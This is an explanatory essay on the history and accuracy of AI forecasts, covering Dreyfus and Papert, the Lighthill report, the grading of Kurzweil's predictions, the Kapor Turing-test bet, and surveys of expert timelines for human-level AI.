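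Dreyfus also considered a stronger argument for AI. The brain obeys the laws of physics, and a digital computer can in principle solve the equations that describe a physical system, so it could reproduce what a brain does. Dreyfus accepted this but denied that it showed the brain itself works in steps, since a chemical solution settles into equilibrium without solving the equations that describe it. He also thought simulating a brain was impossible in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest would take far too long.

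Dreyfus then argued that digital computers had a limit that better programs could not remove. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally what matters is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. A machine that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

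Dreyfus therefore expected digital computers to do well at rote association and simple formal tasks, such as checkers and basic logic, but to make only limited progress on complex formal tasks, such as chess. He thought that understanding everyday language, solving loosely defined problems and recognizing varied patterns would need an entirely different kind of machine. He concluded that "the boundary is near" and recommended that people and computers work together in the meantime.

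In his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus set out four assumptions behind AI research:

- Biological: the brain works with something like on/off switches.
- Psychological: the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information.
- Epistemological: people can express all intelligent behavior as formal rules, even if the mind doesn't follow those rules.
- Ontological: the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense independently of the others.

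Dreyfus rejected all four assumptions and argued that intelligence depends on having a body, human needs and a situation to act in. The epistemological assumption mattered most for forecasting, because a program could behave intelligently without copying the brain or the mind.

### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a long and angry rebuttal of Dreyfus in 1968. He began his discussion of chess with a game from 1967. Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play a program by Richard Greenblatt while one of Dreyfus's later papers was in press, and the program won easily. A computing newsletter printed the game next to Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus objected that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

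That is a fair reading of the sentence, but Dreyfus had also written that the boundary was near. Greenblatt's program was soon playing respectable tournament chess. So in 1967 computer chess was much better than Dreyfus had led readers to expect, though nowhere near the world champion Simon had predicted.

Papert also found technical errors. To explain why computers could play checkers well, Dreyfus had written that a program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven. That gives 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, sequences of twenty moves, which would take roughly 2,500 years to check at a million a second. Checkers programs therefore had to be selective or look less far ahead, as chess programs did, so the two games differed only in degree, although Dreyfus had divided them sharply.

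Papert thought the stagnation was largely an illusion, because Dreyfus had relied mostly on an anthology of very early work. Some of the programs in it had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. Dreyfus had also described machines that could read printed books as an increasingly distant prospect. By 1968, Papert wrote, people could buy several dozen kinds of print reader, and the main obstacle had been making them cheaper than human typists.

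He also had a good answer to the horse-racing argument. Dreyfus had compared machines with a human who never misses anything. But people overlook relevant facts too, so a machine that sometimes does worse than an intelligent person may still be as intelligent as most people.

Papert's most important argument was that people's inability to say how they recognize a face or a game doesn't show that a digital computer can't do it. Observers watching a sealed computer sort blocks into two stacks might try to describe how it chooses in terms of edges and shapes. They might find approximate rules but never the exact one, and conclude that no program could do what the computer does. Yet the computer is running a program, whose instructions move data around and may not correspond to anything the observers would recognize as a rule about blocks.

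Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. Papert thought the main barriers to a mildly intelligent robot were money and skilled people. He mentioned ideas that might need a hundred person-years of programming or a billion bits of memory. If he thought that would be enough, he was much too optimistic, because a billion bits is only 125 megabytes, which many home computers had by about 2000.

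Papert also dismissed the "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organizing machines. Today's neural networks, which typically start with random connection strengths and adjust them by learning from data, are closer to those machines than to the programs he was defending.

Dreyfus and Papert both made the dispute personal. Dreyfus had compared AI research to alchemy and accused Simon of giving the impression, in a 1962 article, that a champion chess program was almost ready. Papert showed that the article was about people following written rules to find winning moves. Four months after it appeared, Simon and his colleagues had openly called their chess programs mediocre, and Dreyfus had quoted this himself. Papert accused Dreyfus of "intellectual atrocities" and said that he knew nothing about the technical issues. Dreyfus later recalled that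 AI researchers at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain, criticism of AI directly affected its funding. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to review the field. His 1973 report divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and robot-building meant to connect the two. He saw value in automation and brain research but thought that robot-building had failed to connect them and that the field as a whole had fallen far short of its promises.

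Lighthill's main technical explanation was combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities grows so quickly with the size of a problem that methods which work on small examples fail on real ones. In chess, with about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 900 sequences of two moves and 729 million sequences of six.

The BBC televised a debate that year at the Royal Institution in London, where Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. John McCarthy, the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory argued against him. McCarthy rejected Lighthill's three-way division because he saw AI as the study of intelligent problem-solving, whether or not it helped to explain the brain or automate a factory. The report still led to severe cuts, and only a few British universities kept substantial AI research.

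Combinatorial explosion was an obstacle for the programs of 1973. Later researchers got around it with much faster computers and programs that learn which possibilities are worth examining.

### How the criticisms look now

Dreyfus was right that the ten-year predictions would fail, and he understood much of why. Programmers never managed to write enough rules to capture ordinary language or common sense. Machine translation and image recognition became good only when programs learned from large numbers of examples. Bar-Hillel had said that translation would require machines that could learn, and Dreyfus quoted him approvingly.

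But those learning programs run on digital computers, and they now do much of what Dreyfus thought needed another kind of machine. Language models can easily tell which kind of pen the box was in. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, reviewed the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation and judged that neural networks outperformed humans in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving. Since then, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so problem solving is largely no longer an exception.

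Chess and Go programs undermined his argument in different ways. Deep Blue relied heavily on fast search and beat the world chess champion without anything like Dreyfus's fringe consciousness. AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program, used learned pattern recognition to evaluate positions, as Wollowski notes. This is much closer to how Dreyfus described human players, yet it ran on a digital computer.

In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted an AI tradition that used logic to manipulate symbols with one that used statistics and learning to imitate networks of neurons. The success of the second tradition supports Hubert's criticism of the first, but not his 1965 conclusion, which covered every program for a digital computer. He had argued that because people cannot write down the rules for everyday intelligence, digital computers cannot have it. The conclusion does not follow,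 as Papert had already shown with his sealed computer. In training, a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers until its answers improve, and nobody has to state the rules.

The claim that intelligence requires a body is harder to judge. Language models learned to converse, translate and reason without one, which counts against the strong version of the claim. A defender could reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies. In 1967, Dreyfus made the more specific claim that a computer was unlikely to calculate fast enough for a robot arm to play ping-pong. That has clearly proved wrong, since a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 matches against human players in 2024.

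Armstrong and colleagues consider Dreyfus's paper astonishingly prescient, and often right for the right reasons, but think he pushed his conclusions too far. They say people in 1965 had good reason to doubt him, since he was an outsider who contradicted the experts based mostly on his own judgment. They think AI researchers should at least have taken seriously that he might be partly right, and watched to see whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued.

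This advice is sensible, but Armstrong and colleagues are probably too kind to Dreyfus's scholarship. They say he seemed very knowledgeable about work in AI, and do not discuss Papert's evidence that Dreyfus used old sources and misread some of them. The comparison between Dreyfus and the Dartmouth organizers is also weak evidence about whom to trust in general, because outsiders who were wrong are usually forgotten. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that most outsiders' predictions are wrong.

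## Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil based his deadlines on the falling price of computing, whereas the first AI researchers had based theirs on a few working programs. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he also made more than a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019. People have now graded both sets, with scores from 7% to 86%. The highest score is Kurzweil's own, and no independent grader put him above about half.

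### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil developed the first scanner that could read any typeface and used it to build a reading machine for the blind. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he recalls that he started collecting data on technology about thirty years earlier, after noticing that most inventions fail because of bad timing. He found that basic measures of information technology, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys, grow exponentially, even during wars and recessions. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

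His explanation is that engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, and researchers then look for a replacement, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil counts Moore's law, the doubling of components on a chip about every two years, as the fifth stage in a series that began with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. He also thinks computing has grown doubly exponentially, meaning that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Kurzweil's own law covers only information technology, and he does not claim it can predict which company or product will win.

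To turn such a curve into a dated prediction, Kurzweil also has to estimate how much computing power a task needs and how people will use that power. For example, he estimated that the human brain performs 20 quadrillion calculations a second and predicted that a $4,000 computer would match it by 2019.

The predicted dates depend heavily on the doubling time. If computing per dollar doubles every *d* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in *T* years. Over 30 years, doubling every two years gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768, while doubling every three years gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024, or 1/32 as much. At the slower rate, the 32,768-fold improvement takes 45 years instead of 30. Mistakes about how much computing is needed to match the brain matter less. If it takes ten times as much as Kurzweil assumed, a two-year doubling time makes up the difference in less than seven years.

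Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, found that Kurzweil tended to round growth rates up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. According to Luu, the actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

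Kurzweil also applies his law to biological evolution and the history of the universe. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that he describes the spread of order as the "purpose" of technological change and the singularity as our "destiny". Stuart Armstrong, who helped review the Dartmouth proposal, thinks this broader law is almost certainly wrong, because a few more meteor impacts could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years and a worse plague could have delayed the industrial revolution. He thinks the narrower claim about computing is much stronger, because it is hard to imagine a recent history in which technological civilization continued but computers did not improve exponentially.

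### Why 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expected that by 2029 researchers would have reverse-engineered the brain and used what they learned to build an AI that could pass as human. He dated the singularity to 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence produced in that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. His singularity differs somewhat from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion because he expects people to merge with their machines.

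The research group AI Impacts questions this reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. It is unclear why a factor of a billion should mark the turning point, when the AI that Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would presumably transform the world already. The group also notes that he uses the hardware produced in one year where he needs the total in existence. If production doubles every year, though, all the hardware ever made equals 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the latest year's output, so correcting this mistake moves the date by only about a year. The choice of threshold matters much more, and 2045 is best read as a rough upper limit.

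### Who graded him, and how

Kurzweil divided his predictions for 2009 into 147 items. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He mostly used "essentially correct" for predictions that would come true within a few years. For example, he had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. The fastest machine in 2010 ran at about an eighth of that speed, but IBM was building one that would reach the target in 2012. Kurzweil argues that such misses are small because his critics had said he was off by decades or centuries.

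Armstrong began with ten paragraphs chosen at random and judged five of them at least weakly true. If Kurzweil's real success rate were 86%, a random ten would contain five or fewer correct predictions less than 1% of the time. Armstrong then reported results from two groups of volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil*. The nine he recruited himself worked through 172 statements in random order and made 531 assessments. One person made about a third of these, but giving each volunteer equal weight barely changed the totals. The other group graded the predictions on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for useful work. Their result is less reliable because the grading was neither blinded nor randomized.

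Armstrong recruited 34 graders for the 2019 predictions, and they made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements (*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, 2020). In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to ignore how trivial or specific a prediction was, and to ignore changes caused by COVID-19. The pandemic had just moved much teaching online, as Kurzweil had predicted for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

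Luu used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited to support the 86% figure. The list covered several target dates, and Luu counted 4 of 59 predictions as correct, or 7 of 62 if he included three arguable cases.

| Graders | Sample | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | Broad reading of the wording; a few years late still counts | 86% correct or essentially correct |
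| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements for 2009 | Five-point scale; true by 2011 counts | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | Predictions for 2009 | Not blinded or randomized | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements for 2019 | Five-point scale; must be true in 2019 | 24% true or weakly true, 67% false or weakly false |
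| Luu, 2022 | 59 predictions from Wikipedia, several dates | As written; every part must be true | 7% correct |

The drop from 42% to 24% suggests that Kurzweil did worse over twenty years than over ten. But part of the drop may come from stricter grading, since the first group of volunteers allowed predictions two extra years to come true and the second allowed none.

### Grading a compound prediction

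Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would come in sizes as small as a ring, a pin or a credit card and as large as a thin book. He graded this as essentially correct, citing examples such as book-sized computers and the iPod nano, a music player that people wore on their clothes and that was not much larger than a credit card. Luu graded Wikipedia's version of the prediction as wrong, reasoning that it required all four sizes and only the book-sized computers existed.

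Another grader could reasonably split the sentence into four claims. The book was right, the credit card was close, the pin was debatable and the ring was wrong, so Kurzweil would get somewhere between one and three out of four. Suppose a list has ten predictions, each with four parts, and two parts of each came true. Graders who agree completely about what happened could score the list at 0% if they require every part to be right, 50% if they count the parts separately, or 100% if they give credit for the general direction.

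Splitting predictions into separate statements can distort their scores. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, so a failed prediction scored 50%. Splitting can also count the same mistake more than once. The 2019 graders unanimously marked five statements as false, and all five were about realistic virtual presence or touch.

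The broad reading is hardest to defend when it makes a prediction already true at the time it was made. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie discusses a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and the environment. Rennie points out that if smartphones count as fulfilling this prediction, many people in the audience already had one in their pocket.

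Rennie picked examples rather than calculating a total, and he also checked whether the successful predictions were original. The French government had been handing out free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 people in France were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Admirers often credit Kurzweil with predicting the rise of the internet three years later, in 1990. Armstrong ignored originality because successful predictions tend to look obvious afterwards. This makes his scores more objective, but they don't measure how much foresight Kurzweil had. For example, the prediction that the 2019 graders rated most accurate was that "the human underclass continues as an issue".

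Armstrong calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, and suggests paying more attention to Kurzweil's model than to his judgment. Armstrong seems right about the self-assessment. The case for "acceptable" is weaker, because nobody asked other technologists in 1999 to judge the same predictions, and Kurzweil gave no probabilities from which to calculate a Brier score.

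### Late or wrong?

Some readers think Kurzweil describes the right future but gets the dates wrong. If he is consistently ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true in 2039. Armstrong suggested grading them again in both years, though he expects a mixture of correct, premature and mistaken predictions. He also noted that many of the predictions will stay true once they become true, so the score should rise with time anyway.

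In 1999 Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029. A ten-year delay would move that date to 2039, and a doubling of the time would move it to 2059. There is some reason to expect less delay. A commenter on Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. For example, carbon nanotubes did not replace silicon, but neural networks, speech recognition and machine translation did come into wide use. The 2029 forecast is mainly about software, so his overall score probably makes it look worse than it should.

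### Allen's and Modis's objections

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Researchers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

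Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they find more special cases and need more complicated theories, so understanding does not speed up as hardware does. They argued that copying the brain would not avoid this problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they compared it to having a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which does not explain how the bird flies. They also objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and could stop holding at any time.

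In his reply, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book and had cited only a 2001 essay. He answered the point about physical laws with an analogy from thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behavior of the whole gas is very predictable, and he thinks the same is true of many competing technology projects taken together.

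On software, Kurzweil cited a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This shows that software can improve faster than hardware on a problem that mathematicians have already defined precisely, but nobody had a comparable definition of intelligence.

Kurzweil replied to the complexity brake that the genome, after compression, contains only about 50 million bytes, so the brain's basic design must be fairly simple and highly repetitive, however complicated the finished brain looks. This does not establish a date, because a short design can still be very hard to discover. But the general point has held up quite well, since the code that trains a modern neural network is also tiny compared with the network it produces.

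Developers built today's leading AI systems from scratch, without needing a detailed understanding of the brain. Allen and Greaves were right that such an understanding was far off, and Kurzweil was wrong to expect AI to depend on it. His emphasis on computing power proved more useful for forecasting AI than their emphasis on neuroscience.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, made a more general objection in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012). He argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, and that apparent exponentials are the early parts of S-shaped curves. In earlier work he had fitted both kinds of curve to lists of major milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that change was already about as fast as it would ever get.

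An exponential and an S-curve are hard to tell apart early on. When growth on the standard (logistic) S-curve has reached a fraction *f* of its ceiling, it is below the matching exponential by that same fraction. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, which would be invisible in most data, and 50% at half the ceiling. If the early doubling time is two years, going from 1% to half the ceiling takes only about 13 years.

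Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve but expects a new one to take over each time. He also accepts that physics sets a final limit, which he thinks computing will reach late this century. So he and Modis disagree mainly about how far away the limit is. Past growth can't settle that, but engineers' knowledge of particular obstacles can help. Luu recalls that around 2000 even undergraduate courses taught that the usual gains in processor speed would soon become harder to achieve, while Kurzweil was forecasting faster growth than ever.

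### The 2029 forecast and the Kapor bet

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, judges chat by text with people and a computer and try to identify the computer. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor doubted that a machine without a body or human experience could talk convincingly about anything a person might bring up, an argument close to Hubert Dreyfus's.

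*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules, which are much stricter than those of most public Turing tests. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of conversation. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

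Even a computer that imitated a person perfectly could fail. If the judges could not tell the computer from the three humans, ranked all four at random, and called whichever they ranked lowest the machine, the computer would pass both parts 9 times in 16, or about 56%. A session includes at least three such trials, but the general rules do not set how many the computer must pass. In three independent trials, a perfect imitator would have about a 92% chance of success if it had to pass only one, and about an 18% chance if it had to pass all three.

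In 2014 the organizers of a much easier contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was not impressed and did not claim to have won. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. By September 2025, forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in response to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

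As of late 2026, human-level AI by 2029 looks far more plausible than most of Kurzweil's critics expected. AI systems can converse on almost any subject and have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. The bet is an imperfect test of that forecast because it rewards passing for an ordinary person. An AI that did nearly all intellectual work better than people could still lose by answering too quickly or knowing too much, unless its developers had trained it to hide its speed and knowledge.

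Kurzweil anticipated that he might narrowly lose his bet with Kapor. In a film he made about the singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil argues that his vision of the future would still have been "essentially correct". A four-year error would be small for a forecast made thirty years ahead, though he would have lost under the rule he agreed to in 2002.

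## Expert dates for human-level AI

Many people besides Kurzweil have predicted when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers have collected dozens of these forecasts from the literature, and since 2016 they have also surveyed AI researchers. The early forecasts whose dates have passed were too optimistic. Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do in 2025 and 2026 were too pessimistic, because AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected.

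### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compiled the database by searching the literature.

Armstrong reduced each of these predictions to a single year. If the predictor named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and if they gave a range, he used the midpoint. Some predictors gave dates only for superintelligence, or for something slightly short of human-level AI. He didn't adjust those dates, because the two kinds were about equally common. Some wordings needed a judgment call, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a deadline thirty years away or a range with its midpoint at fifteen.

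Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala used the dates to test two popular theories about how people choose them. According to one, the Maes-Garreau law, people expect AI to arrive around the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. The dates fit this theory poorly. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

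The other theory is that predictors always put AI 15 to 25 years away, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their career. This theory fit the data better. Of 62 predictions labeled as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those in past failed predictions.

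The comparison with past failures is weaker than it looks, because only predictions that gave a date before 2012 could have failed by then. The failures therefore include no long-range predictions from recent decades.

It can also be rational to keep saying that AI is twenty years away. Suppose AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. It then has a 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, chance of arriving within 20 years. If it doesn't arrive this year, the 50% date becomes a year later. But at that rate, there is only a one-in-eight chance that AI won't arrive within 60 years. Someone who began with this estimate in 1952 should have suspected by 2012 that 3.4% was too high.

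### The spreadsheet error

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the finding about experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. The published data recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. One category, "expert authority", contained 62 predictions, exactly the number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts. Both accepted that this was a mistake.

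"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave a date without explaining it and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Experts who offered a model or an argument went into the other group, so Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Grace found about ten clearly misplaced entries and another thirty that were doubtful for other reasons.

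Armstrong then compared the predictors by field, separating people who worked specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI, another name for human-level AI) from other AI researchers.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

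The groups differed, at least in this small sample, and the people trying to build human-level AI expected it soonest. This doesn't show that they were more accurate, but it removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, which Armstrong and colleagues had repeated in their 2014 paper on famous AI predictions.

The findings that predictions disagree widely and that the Maes-Garreau law fails still hold, because neither depended on the mislabeled column. The clustering of dates a couple of decades ahead also holds in a looser form, since Armstrong still found it in every group except "others".

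### When experts forecast well

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts, which the spreadsheet error does not affect. The psychologist James Shanteau had studied which kinds of task allow experts to develop good judgment. The table below applies his conditions, as Armstrong and Sotala list them, to predicting when human-level AI will arrive and to a narrower task that many forecasters have since taken up, predicting next year's best score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI ability).

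| Condition for good expert judgment | Dating human-level AI | Predicting a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| The subject stays the same | No: methods and hardware keep changing | Partly: the test is fixed but AI changes |
| Experts judge things, not behavior | Mixed: progress depends on what developers and investors do | Mixed, for the same reason |
| Experts agree on what they are judging | No: definitions differ | Yes, once they choose a test |
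| The problem is fairly predictable | Only if no major new ideas are needed | Often, when scores follow a trend |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task is repetitive | No: it happens once | Yes |
| Forecasters get feedback | Very little before the event | Yes, within a year |
| Objective analysis is available | Only for parts, such as hardware costs | Yes |
| The problem splits into parts | To some extent, though many forecasters don't try | To some extent |
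| Decision aids are common | No, at least in 2012 | Yes: past scores and trend lines |

Armstrong and Sotala thought only the tolerance of errors clearly favored AI forecasters, and they considered the lack of feedback especially damaging. An expert can partly make up for missing feedback by breaking the problem down, building a model, or practicing on related questions that resolve sooner.

Experts may disagree about what human-level AI means more than readers expect. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) cites two AI researchers who answered a question about machines "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, even if it behaves differently. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. If they had answered in a short survey, at least one of them would have been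 misunderstood.

Experts now disagree about whether human-level AI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it was impossible.

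Whether we can predict when AI will arrive depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning hard work and money, from insight. Managers can usually estimate grind fairly well. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, usually come out late but not absurdly late. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. Many predictors in the database said AI would arrive when computers matched the brain's processing power. They were treating AI as grind, often without explaining why no new ideas would be needed. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of researchers still thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

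In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues developed these ideas into a general scheme for judging AI predictions. It also covers claims without dates, such as "if someone builds cheap, human-level AI, there will be mass unemployment". The first step is to restate a claim so that evidence could prove it wrong. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognize the truth of a certain statement about itself. Armstrong and colleagues turned this into the more modest and testable prediction that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI.

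The next step is to look for hidden assumptions, partly by imagining that history had gone differently, as Armstrong did with Kurzweil's law. The economist Robin Hanson used the timing of past upheavals, such as farming and industry, to estimate when the next would come. But the industrial revolution might have come much later if Europe had had little coal, so Hanson's model is reliable only if such accidents matter less than most historians would think. These steps usually produce a weaker prediction that is more likely to be true.

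### Whose predictions get counted

People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to spend their careers on it, so AI experts will probably expect human-level AI sooner than equally well-informed outsiders would. AI Impacts guessed that this makes the median predicted date around two decades too early in groups selected for optimism. It also thought that predictions of imminent AI are more likely to be published than predictions of distant AI, and that this makes the dates in public statements up to a decade earlier than those in surveys.

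Surveys avoid the second problem but not the first. The answers vary so widely that many respondents must be wrong by decades, but AI Impacts points out that their combined forecast could still be informative.

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, gives the years by which they thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people:

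- 2016 survey: 2061
- 2022 survey: 2059
- 2023 survey: 2047
- December 2024 survey: 2042

The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. These dates are derived from researchers' survey answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives a few years, each with a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgment calls.

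The wording of the question makes an even bigger difference. When the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 56 years later, in 2098. The two dates are hard to reconcile, since a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The gap was even larger in 2023, at about 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

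Only 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey responded, leaving 1,580 for the analysis. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. This may have had little effect on the results. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in 2025, computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry gave similar forecasts as groups, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it. But only about a quarter of the industry members worked at the five leading companies, so the comparison doesn't settle whether researchers there forecast differently.

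### Mathematics arrived early

The clearest miss in the 2024 survey was the forecast of when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven problems, chosen in 2000, that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median estimate was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

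The 2023 survey had come slightly closer. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives its estimate as 27 years, or about 2050. So researchers' date for this milestone had moved slightly later, and their date for machines doing every task five years earlier.

With a median forecast of 2054, human-level AI in 2026 should have seemed very unlikely, though not impossible. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance by mid-2054 would imply only about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Still, one surprise can't show that a forecast was badly calibrated.

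LEAP asked a similar but easier question in 2025, about whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. If the September solution holds up, the 10% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind by December 2027, which would score 0.86. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

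### Benchmark forecasts

LEAP's participants are 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about world events) and about 1,400 members of the public. In 2025, only 23% of the experts expected AI to nearly master FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2030. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

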